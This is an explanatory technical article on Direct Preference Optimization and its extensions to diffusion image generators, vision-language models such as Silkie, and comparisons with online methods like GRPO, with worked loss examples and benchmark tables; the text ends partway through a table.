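# Direct Preference Optimization for image generation, vision-language models and multi-step reasoning

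## What DPO is and what had to change outside text chat

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a generative model on pairs of outputs, one of which a judge preferred to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They tested it on steering the sentiment of text, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, and it did as well as or better than the more elaborate reinforcement learning then in use. Other researchers soon applied it to image generators, models that answer questions about pictures, and step-by-step reasoning, mostly in mathematics. Each of these uses required changes because of how DPO works.

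After its initial training, a language model can continue almost any text, good or bad. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. SFT uses no rejected examples, so it doesn't show the model which answers to avoid. Preference training adds rejected examples through preference pairs. For each pair, a person or another AI model compares two outputs for the same prompt and marks one as chosen (the winner) and the other as rejected (the loser). These comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, since someone who could not write a good summary can usually tell which of two is better.

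Turning comparisons into a training signal takes some assumption about how judges choose. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every output a hidden score, its reward $r$, and makes the chance of one output beating another depend on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two outputs. Equal rewards give each output a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward output a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as rewards of 1 and 0. This simplifies the mathematics but causes problems later.

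The older way to train a model on preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers first use the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. The language model then generates answers, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) updates the language model in steps of limited size to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying from the starting model. This works, but it requires running several networks and generating text throughout training.

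### The loss

The second stage of that older route has an exact solution on paper, and Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on it. For any reward $r$, the model that best trades reward against the penalty for straying is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, it is the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with its probabilities reweighted towards high-reward answers. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula is of little direct use. But one can turn it round and write the reward in terms of the model:

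$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term now depends on the prompt alone. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, and Bradley–Terry looks only at the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains no separate reward model. For a single pair, the loss (the number that training drives down) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

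with these symbols:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser.
- $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability of output $y$, given prompt $x$, under the model in training, whose adjustable weights are $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training, usually fresh from SFT.
- Each logarithm inside the brackets is a log-ratio. It is zero if training has left that output's probability alone, positive if the probability has risen and negative if it has fallen.
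- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely the model keeps to the reference; a larger value holds it closer. A common choice is 0.1.
- $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The difference in the square brackets is the margin, which measures how much more the winner's likelihood has risen than the loser's during training, relative to the reference model. The full objective is the average loss over all pairs.

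Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are scaled by the same weight, which is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly and shrinks as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weight.

### A falling loss with a falling winner

Before the first update, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. If the winner's log-ratio falls to −5 later in training and the loser's falls to −25, the margin is 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin is 2 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(2) = 0.127$.

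| State of training | Winner's log-ratio | Loser's log-ratio | β × margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both outputs less likely | −5 | −25 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Winner more likely, loser less | +10 | −10 | 2 | 0.127 |

The loss has improved a great deal, yet the winner is about 148 times less likely than it was at the start. Over an answer of a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), that is a drop of about 5% in the probability of each, which would be easy to miss. The last row of the table shows the result one would have hoped for, but its loss is the same, because the loss depends only on how the winner's probability has changed relative to the loser's.

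The winner can become less likely even though the update pushes it up, because the two outputs share one set of weights and the push against the loser also moves the winner. The winner's probability tends to fall further when the model's internal representations of the two outputs are more alike. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) worked out this explanation in *Unintentional Unalignment* and named the effect likelihood displacement. They produced it even with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs.

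Whether this does harm depends on which outputs gain the probability that the preferred answer loses. In the run just described, they included lower-case "yes", which is harmless. But when Razin and colleagues trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. A more realistic experiment went wrong in the same way. They trained a chat version of Llama-3-8B on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar representations in the model prevented the damage, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

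The effect is also common in ordinary training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on held-out test prompts, so it isn't limited to the training examples. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found it in models that take images as input. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found it on school mathematics problems, where the winners became less likely while the margin kept widening.

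### Where the training outputs come from

The DPO loss does not specify where the two outputs come from. On-policy data are outputs sampled from the model in training; off-policy data come from people, other models or older versions of the model. In the original recipe, the reference model generates both answers and people then label them, but Rafailov and colleagues expected most users to use an existing public dataset. In *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) describe the choice between on-policy and off-policy data as a trade-off between relevance and ease of collection. There is some evidence that relevance is worth the extra effort. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) got better results in mathematics from correct steps the model had generated itself than from steps written by people or by GPT-4.

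Even on-policy pairs become outdated, because they were sampled from the model as it was before training. After a few thousand updates, the model's outputs and mistakes are different. One remedy is to train in rounds, sampling and labelling new pairs from the latest version of the model before each round, as Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization does.

Online reinforcement learning goes further by having the model generate new outputs throughout training and updating it based on their scores. One such method, PPO, normally needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward, so that it can tell whether an answer is better or worse than expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids the second network by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing each answer's score with the group's average. If two answers out of eight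 are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to produce correct answers and less likely to produce wrong ones. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Online methods also spend time generating outputs during training, which DPO on a fixed set of pairs avoids.

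### Three obstacles outside text chat

DPO is harder to apply to image generators because its loss needs the probability of each output. This is easy to compute for a language model, which writes one token at a time, each with a known probability. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the answer. A diffusion model, the dominant kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Many denoising paths can end in the same picture, and the picture's probability is the total over all of them, which Liu and colleagues explain is intractable. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions that the probability can also be evaluated by solving a differential equation, but this takes a lot of computation. Diffusion-DPO replaces this probability with an approximation based on how well the model removes noise at individual steps.

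A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, has no such problem with probabilities, so the image can be added to the prompt and the loss left as it is. But both answers in a pair come with the same image, and if the winner also tends to be better worded, the model can learn to tell the two apart without using the image. Wang and colleagues tested for this by training a small model, Bunny-v1.0-3B, on 10,000 pairs from the dataset behind Silkie, an early vision-language model trained with DPO, once with the images and once with every image removed. On MMHalBench, a benchmark of how often models make up what a picture contains, the version trained without images scored about the same or slightly better. The images didn't appear to help in that run, though this is only one small model and one benchmark.

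Chat replies differ in quality by degree, but in multi-step reasoning a chain of thought (the written steps before a final answer) ends in an answer that is right or wrong, and the whole chain gets that answer's label. Lai and colleagues point out that most wrong solutions start out correctly, and the first error often comes midway. Opening lines that winner and loser share word for word do no harm, because they cancel in the margin. But a model seldom phrases a solution the same way twice, so DPO also lowers the probability of the loser's correct steps along with the faulty one. Pang and colleagues note that on multiple-choice questions with four options, a bad chain can reach the right answer by luck and be labeled the winner. Step-DPO narrows each pair to the single step where the error occurs. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization still compares whole chains, but adds a term to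 the loss that keeps up the winner's probability.

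## Text-to-image models: Diffusion-DPO and its re-tests

Wallace and colleagues proposed Diffusion-DPO in 2023. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first application of DPO to diffusion models.

A diffusion model learns by repairing pictures that its developers have deliberately spoiled. They take a real picture $y_0$, draw random noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

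$$y_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\; y_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ sets the mixture of picture and noise. At small $t$, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is close to 1 and the picture is almost intact, while at the last step, $T$, it is almost all noise. The network takes the noisy picture, the prompt $x$ and the step number as input and predicts the noise, and its loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a picture, the model removes part of the predicted noise at each step, often over 50 steps.

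### From the probability of an image to an error in predicting noise

Diffusion-DPO uses the probability of a whole denoising path, from pure noise $y_T$ to finished picture $y_0$, because summing the probabilities of all paths to a picture is intractable. The theory behind DPO allows this because it penalises differences between the model and the reference model. Two models' paths differ at least as much as their finished pictures do, so a penalty on paths is at least as strict.

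The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its log-ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{0:T}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{0:T}|x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t-1}|y_t,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{t-1}|y_t,x)}$$

This is still too much to compute for every pair, because there are up to 1,000 steps and many possible paths to average over. But $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so the loss of an average is never larger than the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality). Training can therefore pick one step at random for each pair and minimize an upper bound on the original loss.

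The dataset holds only finished pictures, and recovering the paths the model would have taken to them requires too much computation. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to both pictures with the mixing formula above and treats the results as points on their paths. This substitution is an approximation, not a bound.

Finally, each denoising step follows a bell curve centred on the model's best guess. The logarithm of a bell curve is, apart from constants, minus a multiple of the squared distance from its centre, so the log-ratio turns into a difference between squared errors. Let $E_\theta$ be the squared error in predicting the noise for the model in training and $E_{\text{ref}}$ the same for the reference model, with $w$ and $l$ marking the winner and the loser. In the form that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, use, the loss for one pair is

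$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(E_\theta^w - E_{\text{ref}}^w\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E_\theta^l - E_{\text{ref}}^l\big)\right]\right)$$

where $\beta$ has absorbed the number of steps and other constants. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BideDPO*, put the idea more simply: an image's reward is the reduction in denoising error compared with the reference model. Each update takes four noise predictions, one by each model on each picture.

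Suppose $\beta = 50$ and all errors start at 0.10. If the winner's error rises to 0.12 and the loser's to 0.20, the bracket is $0.01 - 0.05 = -0.04$, and multiplying by $-50$ gives 2.

| State of training | Winner's error | Loser's error | β × margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first update | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both pictures predicted worse | 0.12 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Winner predicted better, loser worse | 0.08 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.127 |

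As with text, the last two rows have the same loss, even though in the middle row the model has become worse at restoring the picture that people preferred. The numbers are illustrative. Real runs use a $\beta$ in the hundreds or thousands, where much smaller changes in error produce the same margin.

### Pick-a-Pic and the automatic scorers

Most Diffusion-DPO experiments use Pick-a-Pic, a dataset from a public website where people typed a prompt, looked at two generated images and chose one or declared a tie. Li and colleagues count 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts in its second version, after removing the ties, which made up about 12% of pairs. The images came from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5), and from a test version of SDXL, the larger successor to SD 1.5. They are therefore off-policy for SD 1.5 and SDXL, the two open models that researchers usually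 train on them.

The labels are noisy. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that most pairs differ only slightly in estimated quality, and often the difference is just one of style, so another person might easily have chosen the other image. Some prompts are also sexual or violent. The researchers generated 200 images from three short prompts, such as "a woman standing", and checked them by hand. Training on the full dataset had increased harmful images by at least 30% for every prompt.

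Researchers mostly use other models to judge the trained models. PickScore, HPS V2 and ImageReward predict which image a person would prefer for a given prompt. The LAION aesthetic score rates looks alone, and CLIP measures how well image and text match. These scorers are inexpensive and consistent, but a higher score only predicts that people would like the picture more. PickScore is the weakest evidence here because it was trained on Pick-a-Pic. If a model trained on the same dataset gains on PickScore, it has learned the tastes in that dataset, including any quirks, and other people may not share them. Scorers that rate one image at a time also miss a loss of variety, and none of the five tests for harmful content.

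Yang and colleagues' main experiment shows that a scorer can largely miss a difference that people see. They trained SDXL on only 5,000 pairs, chosen for a large PickScore gap and clear, varied prompts. This took 18 GPU-hours, compared with 1,760 for the full data. On one set of test prompts, the two versions had nearly the same PickScore, with 0.2317 for the filtered data and 0.2310 for the full data. But over 400 prompts, people preferred the filtered version's images 54.8% of the time and the full version's 37.0%.

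### What the re-tests found

Fu et al. and Li et al. both compared Diffusion-DPO with the untrained models and with SFT, which here means imitating only the preferred images. The table shows their results on the HPS V2 test prompts. Higher is better for both scorers.

| Model | Training | PickScore, Fu and colleagues | PickScore, Li and colleagues | ImageReward, Fu and colleagues | ImageReward, Li and colleagues |
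|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | None | 0.2088 | 0.2089 | −0.0469 | −0.1175 |
| SD 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2133 | 0.1705 | 0.1271 |
| SD 1.5 | SFT | 0.2168 | 0.2159 | 0.6619 | 0.5607 |
| SDXL | None | 0.2290 | 0.2271 | 0.9047 | 0.6749 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2288 | 0.2314 | 1.0159 | 0.9610 |
| SDXL | SFT | 0.2228 | 0.2277 | 0.8528 | 0.6998 |

The two groups agree on SD 1.5. Diffusion-DPO improves the model, and in Fu and colleagues' test its images beat the base model's in 66.75% of comparisons, averaged over the five scorers. But plain SFT scores higher on both measures. For this model, using the rejected images seems to have had no advantage over imitating the preferred ones, which is easier.

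On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO beats SFT in both tests, but the groups disagree about its gain over the base model. Fu and colleagues found a flat PickScore and a PickScore win rate of 48.25%, while Li and colleagues found a clear rise and a win rate of 70.5%. Yang and colleagues also found a rise, from 0.2271 to 0.2310. Li's and Yang's groups both scored the publicly released Diffusion-DPO version of SDXL, and Fu's group had a policy of using released versions where they existed. The disagreement therefore probably comes from how each group generated or scored its images. Fu's and Li's groups got different scores even for the base model.

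The origin of the images may explain why SFT helps SD 1.5 so much more than SDXL. Many of the winning images came from models stronger than SD 1.5, so imitating them improves it. The winning images came from an early version of SDXL or from weaker models, so SDXL has less to gain from imitating them.

### Both errors rise, and a safeguard

The case in the middle row of the worked example also occurs in practice. When Fu and colleagues tracked Diffusion-DPO training on SD 1.5, the margin widened as intended, but the errors on both the winner and the loser increased. As training continued, the scores rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and the images became oversaturated and distorted.

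Their remedy, Diffusion-SDPO, weakens the push against the loser whenever it would harm the winner. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and loser's errors, the directions in which each error grows fastest. An update moves against $g_w$ and along $\lambda g_l$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the loser. For a small step of size $\eta$, the winner's error changes by about

$$-\eta\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \lambda\, g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

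If $g_w \cdot g_l$ is zero or negative, pushing the loser away does not raise the winner's error, and $\lambda$ stays at 1. If it is positive, the winner's error will not rise as long as $\lambda$ is at most $\|g_w\|^2 / (g_w \cdot g_l)$. The method multiplies this limit by $1-\mu$, where $\mu$ is a safety margin between 0 and 1, and caps the result at 1. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 2$, the limit is 0.5, and the SD 1.5 setting of $\mu = 0.9$ reduces it to 0.05.

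Computing exact gradients over all of the model's weights would make training about 72% slower. Fu and colleagues instead use gradients with respect to the network's output, which adds almost no time. This makes the guarantee approximate, and even with exact gradients it holds only for small steps.

On SD 1.5, the safeguard raised the average win rate over the base model from 66.75% to 77.30%, and ImageReward from 0.1705 to 0.6211. That brings Diffusion-DPO roughly level with SFT, as expected when the loser's weight is cut so far that the update mostly trains on the winner. On SDXL, the average win rate rose only from 54.33% to 57.63%.

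The effect was much larger on FLUX.1-dev, a newer model with 12 billion parameters. FLUX uses flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. The loss uses the error in that prediction but is otherwise unchanged. Fu and colleagues trained the model on 186,000 pairs of their own. Plain Diffusion-DPO lowered its score on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects, colours and positions, from 0.66 to 0.23. When they ran the plain version at a hundredth of the learning rate, the model hardly changed. With the safeguard and the original rate, it reached 0.71. They don't report any learning rate between those two, so a better-tuned plain version might have done well. Plain DPO did help another flow-matching model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, in tests by Li and colleagues, raising its ImageReward score from 1.1211 to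 1.2775.

Li and colleagues explain Diffusion-DPO's weakness differently. They argue that its loss penalises the model for missing any kind of image that the ideal model would produce, so training spreads the model's output across all of them. Their method, DMPO, reverses the comparison and penalises images that the ideal model would not produce, which favours concentrating output on the best kind. In their tests on SD 1.5, DMPO beat SFT, with an ImageReward of 0.6350. But Fu and colleagues, who wrote their own version because no official code was available, got only 0.3171, well below SFT, and again saw the winner's error drift upwards. Adding their safeguard raised DMPO's score to 0.7061.

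### DPO against GRPO on a token-by-token generator

Janus-Pro generates an image token by token, as a language model generates text, so the ordinary DPO loss applies. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used Janus-Pro to compare DPO with GRPO.

GRPO and DPO used the same 5,600 prompts, four images per prompt and the same reward models. GRPO generated its images during training and learned from all four, whereas DPO used a fixed set of pairs, each made of the best and worst of four images the model had generated beforehand. The prompts came from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of long descriptions with several objects and attributes. GenEval, whose prompts are short and begin "a photo of", tested whether the gains carried over.

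| Reward used in training | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
| ImageReward | 55.67 | 49.76 | 77.67 | 79.26 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.91 | 48.01 | 80.03 | 80.99 |
| Fine-tuned vision-language judge | 55.10 | 53.11 | not tested | not tested |
| The benchmark's own scoring tools | 57.81 | 50.01 | 78.86 | 79.44 |

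On prompts like those it was trained on, DPO beat GRPO under all five rewards, by 2 to 8 points. On GenEval, GRPO led under all four rewards tested, by 0.6 to 1.9 points, and DPO fell below the untrained model under two of them. The largest drop was in drawing the right number of objects. With ImageReward as the reward, DPO lowered that score from 54.37 to 43.44, while GRPO raised it to 62.50. Repeating DPO in rounds with new images raised the T2I-CompBench score further, but after several rounds it lowered the GenEval score.

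DPO's largest lead, 57.81 to 50.01, came when the tools used for training also graded the test, so it partly measures how well each method fits a known scorer. Groups of four are also small for GRPO, which compares each image with its group's average, because an average of four is rough. Later image work uses groups of 16 or 24.

### Online training of flow-matching models

GRPO needs a model to produce varied outputs and assign probabilities to them. A flow-matching model normally does neither conveniently, because the initial noise fully determines its output. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds fresh noise at each step and corrects the step so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. Each step is then drawn from a normal distribution, so its probability can be computed. *Flow-GRPO* also cuts generation during training from 40 steps to 10, which made training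 more than four times faster. The resulting images were rougher but still good enough to rank.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained with groups of 24 images. For GenEval, the reward was computed with an object detector, and for counting prompts it was 1 minus the relative error in the number of objects. GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. Accuracy on a separate task, rendering specified words in the image, rose from 59% to 92%.

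The GenEval result isn't comparable with the Janus-Pro figures, because the training prompts came from GenEval's templates and the reward from its checker. The researchers did remove test prompts from the training set. Some of the skill carried over to cases not covered in training. On object types absent from training, accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. After training on two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

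A penalty for straying from the original model preserved image quality without lowering the GenEval score. A separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. When PickScore was the reward, removing the penalty left the quality scores intact, but the model began to use a single style and draw nearly the same picture whatever noise it started from, a loss of variety that average scores did not reveal.

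Liu and colleagues also compared their method, Flow-GRPO, with Flow-DPO, which applies the DPO loss to flow-matching models. Both methods generated groups of the same size, and DPO used the best and worst image of each group as a pair. Offline DPO drew all its images from the original model, while online DPO switched to the latest model every 40 updates. Flow-GRPO did best on both GenEval-style prompts and PickScore, by what they call a significant margin, though they show the results only as learning curves. Online DPO beat offline DPO, so fresh data accounts for part of Flow-GRPO's advantage. Online DPO was also sensitive to $\beta$, and training could collapse if $\beta$ was too small.

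DPO remains useful where preferences are easier to state as pairs than as a score. Zhou and colleagues used it to train versions of FLUX to follow both a prompt and a guiding image, such as a depth map, when the two conflict. With ordinary pairs, in which the winning image satisfied both requirements and the losing image satisfied neither, the model often followed the guiding image and neglected the prompt. Training on separate pairs for each requirement, which the model generated and a vision-language model checked, improved both. With depth maps, the rate at which images matched the prompt rose by 15%.

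By 2026, online methods had become prominent for large image generators. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, call GRPO especially influential in fine-tuning large generative models. DPO played a small part in training *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), a model that both interprets and generates images. Its developers used online reinforcement learning to train four specialist versions, for aesthetics, text in images, editing and infographics, and then combined them into one model. They also used DPO, but only for the infographics specialist. A first round of GRPO taught this specialist to render text accurately, DPO on curated pairs then improved its overall visual quality, and a final round of GRPO targeted both.

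## Vision-language models: Silkie and the VLFeedback dataset

Vision-language models often hallucinate, describing things that are not in the picture. In 2023 the human-labelled preference datasets meant to correct this were small. RLHF-V had about 1,400 examples, and LLaVA-RLHF had 10,000, which cost about $0.50 each. *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model, to label a preference dataset called VLFeedback, then used DPO to train a model, also named Silkie, on it.

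The work has two versions. The December 2023 paper describes 80,258 instructions, and the October 2024 paper that replaced it, *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), describes 82,385. The 2,127 added instructions are all red-teaming prompts, meant to draw out harmful answers. The figures below come from the later version unless otherwise noted.

### How GPT-4V labelled the pairs

Each instruction is a question or request about an image. The researchers took them from ten existing datasets, which cover everyday conversation, documents, medical images and questions with misleading premises. For each instruction, they collected answers from at least four models, picked at random from a pool of twelve. The pool included GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Chat, the model they later trained. GPT-4V then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the answer matches the picture)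 and ethics. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average rating became the winner.

The four answers to each instruction can be paired in six ways, which would give about 494,000 pairs across the dataset. It has 399,400, probably because the researchers discarded ties. The labelling cost about $0.004 per instruction, or roughly $330 in total.

To check the labels, the researchers asked people to judge 200 random pairs. GPT-4V agreed with them 76% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. On 200 red-teaming pairs, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time, compared with 69% among the people themselves. The 2023 paper had reported 83.1% agreement, but on only 100 pairs. Two judges choosing at random would agree half the time, so 76% agreement means many of the labels are open to dispute.

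GPT-4V may also make different errors from people. One question asked whether there was a white-framed analogue clock on the wall. One answer correctly said the clock was on the right, and all the human annotators agreed. GPT-4V missed the clock, so it rated that answer 1 for faithfulness and rated the answer that denied there was a clock 5. Training on this pair teaches a model to say that visible objects are absent.

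GPT-4V gave its own answers an average score of 4.70, compared with 3.95 for the next-best model. It may well have been the strongest of the twelve models, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it could favour its own style and long, detailed answers.

### Silkie before and after

Qwen-VL-Chat has about seven billion parameters. Training it for three passes over the data took less than 20 hours on 16 GPUs. Most of the pairs were off-policy because other models had written most of the answers.

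| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen-VL-Chat | Silkie | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception | Yes/no questions on objects, colours, landmarks and text in images | 1439.1 | 1539.6 | 7.0% |
| MME cognition | Yes/no questions on common sense, arithmetic, translation and code | 362.5 | 397.1 | 9.5% |
| MMHal-Bench | Hallucination, rated by GPT-4 from 0 to 6 | 2.89 | 3.02 | 4.5% |
| MM-Vet | Open questions that combine several skills, graded by GPT-4 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 9.2% |
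| MathVista | Mathematics with figures and diagrams | 40.0 | 42.5 | 6.3% |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 35.9 | 37.4 | 4.2% |

Both papers report gains of 6.9% and 9.5% on MME, measured relative to the starting score rather than in percentage points. MME perception has a maximum of 2,000, so Silkie's 100-point gain is 5% of the scale. The 6.9% is calculated from the first paper's slightly higher baseline of 1440.5.

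The gain on MMHal-Bench is hard to interpret. The benchmark has only 96 questions, and its scores vary between research groups. Li and colleagues report 2.42 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a common open model, while Wang and colleagues report 2.19 in *mDPO*, a difference larger than Silkie's improvement of 0.13. *mDPO* also quotes more convincing results for Silkie on two other tests. On Object HalBench, the share of answers that mention absent objects fell from 36.0% to 25.3%. On AMBER, the share of objects in the picture that Silkie mentioned rose slightly, from 53.2% to 55.8%, so it had not cut its errors just by saying less.

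DPO on VLFeedback also improved two versions of LLaVA-Next. The version built on the language model Vicuna improved on five of six benchmarks, with MM-Vet rising from 38.2 to 44.1. The version built on Mistral improved on four and tied on one. Both scored slightly lower on MMMU.

DPO on the whole dataset made little difference to the model's safety because few of the pairs concerned harmful requests. When the researchers trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the red-teaming pairs alone, its average safety score rose from 5.71 to 7.19 out of 10, and its MME perception score did not fall. GPT-4V both labelled the training pairs and graded this test, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4V's particular standards.

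### Imitation, simpler labels and human labels

GPT-4V's answers were much better than Qwen-VL-Chat's, so the model might have gained as much by copying them. Li and colleagues tested this with SFT on GPT-4V's answers from VLFeedback. This model beat Silkie on MME perception, 1582.5 to 1539.6, and on MM-Vet, 50.7 to 49.9, but it fell below the original model on MathVista and MMMU. They also compared a second SFT model, trained on ShareGPT4V, a collection of detailed image descriptions. One of the two SFT models had the highest MMHal-Bench score of all the models, 3.30. Silkie's advantage over imitation was that it improved on the original model on all six benchmarks, although it didn't score highest on every one.

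Two other controls kept DPO but replaced GPT-4V's ratings with a simple rule. Always preferring the longest answer cut MME perception to 1333.5, and always preferring GPT-4V's answer cut it to 1210.0, so the ratings evidently reflected more than an answer's length or author. Part of the second drop occurred because the model gave detailed replies to yes-or-no questions. In the 2023 paper, the same rules gave scores of 1393.8 and 1460.9, the second higher than the model scored before DPO. How much the rules lower the score is therefore uncertain, but Silkie outscored both in each paper.

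Rejected answers can also be useful without DPO. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (Zhu, 2025) used the mistakes in them to build ordinary SFT examples about the image. This approach had the best overall results in a controlled comparison with plain SFT and three preference methods, including a form of DPO. It also needs less memory because it does not keep a reference model loaded.

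To compare GPT-4V's labels with human ones, Li and colleagues trained one model on RLHF-V's 1,400 human-labelled examples and another on the best and worst answers to 1,400 VLFeedback prompts. Training on the VLFeedback sample improved scores on MME perception and MM-Vet and left hallucination about the same. Training on RLHF-V reduced hallucination, which the dataset was designed to do, but scores on MME cognition and MM-Vet fell.

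In *RLHF-V*, Yu (2024) found that training on GPT-4V's answers helped less than training on human feedback. On MMHal-Bench, human feedback lowered the Muffin model's hallucination rate from 68.8% to 52.1%, while SFT on GPT-4V's answers lowered it to 62.5%. In a human evaluation, the overall hallucination rate fell from 74.7% to 55.5% with human feedback but was 75.3% after SFT.

Two other DPO methods construct their own preference pairs. POVID inserts hallucinations into good answers to create the rejected responses, while HA-DPO uses GPT-4 to find and correct hallucinations in image descriptions. Li and colleagues tested both on LLaVA-v1.5-7B. POVID raised the MMHal-Bench score from 2.42 to 2.69 but lowered MME perception from 1510.7 to 1423.9. HA-DPO lowered both scores slightly. Both methods started from a weaker model and used different data, so the results aren't a controlled comparison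 with VLFeedback.

### Making the image matter

The benchmarks above don't settle whether DPO teaches a model to look more carefully at the image. Bunny, the small model from the first section, did about as well when trained without the images. Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds a second kind of pair in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. With $m_w$ as the original image, $m_l$ as a degraded one and $x$ as the question, the added loss is

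$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|m_w,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|m_w,x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|m_l,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|m_l,x)}\right]\right)$$

Both halves of this loss contain the same answer $y_w$, so better wording can't lower it. The model has to make the answer more likely with the original image than with the degraded one, which Wang and colleagues made with a random crop of 0–20% of the original. An anchor term also penalises the model if $y_w$ becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

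| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench: answers with absent objects | AMBER: real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, 3B | None | 2.11 | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| Bunny, 3B | DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| Bunny, 3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5, 7B | None | 2.19 | 54.7% | 51.8% |
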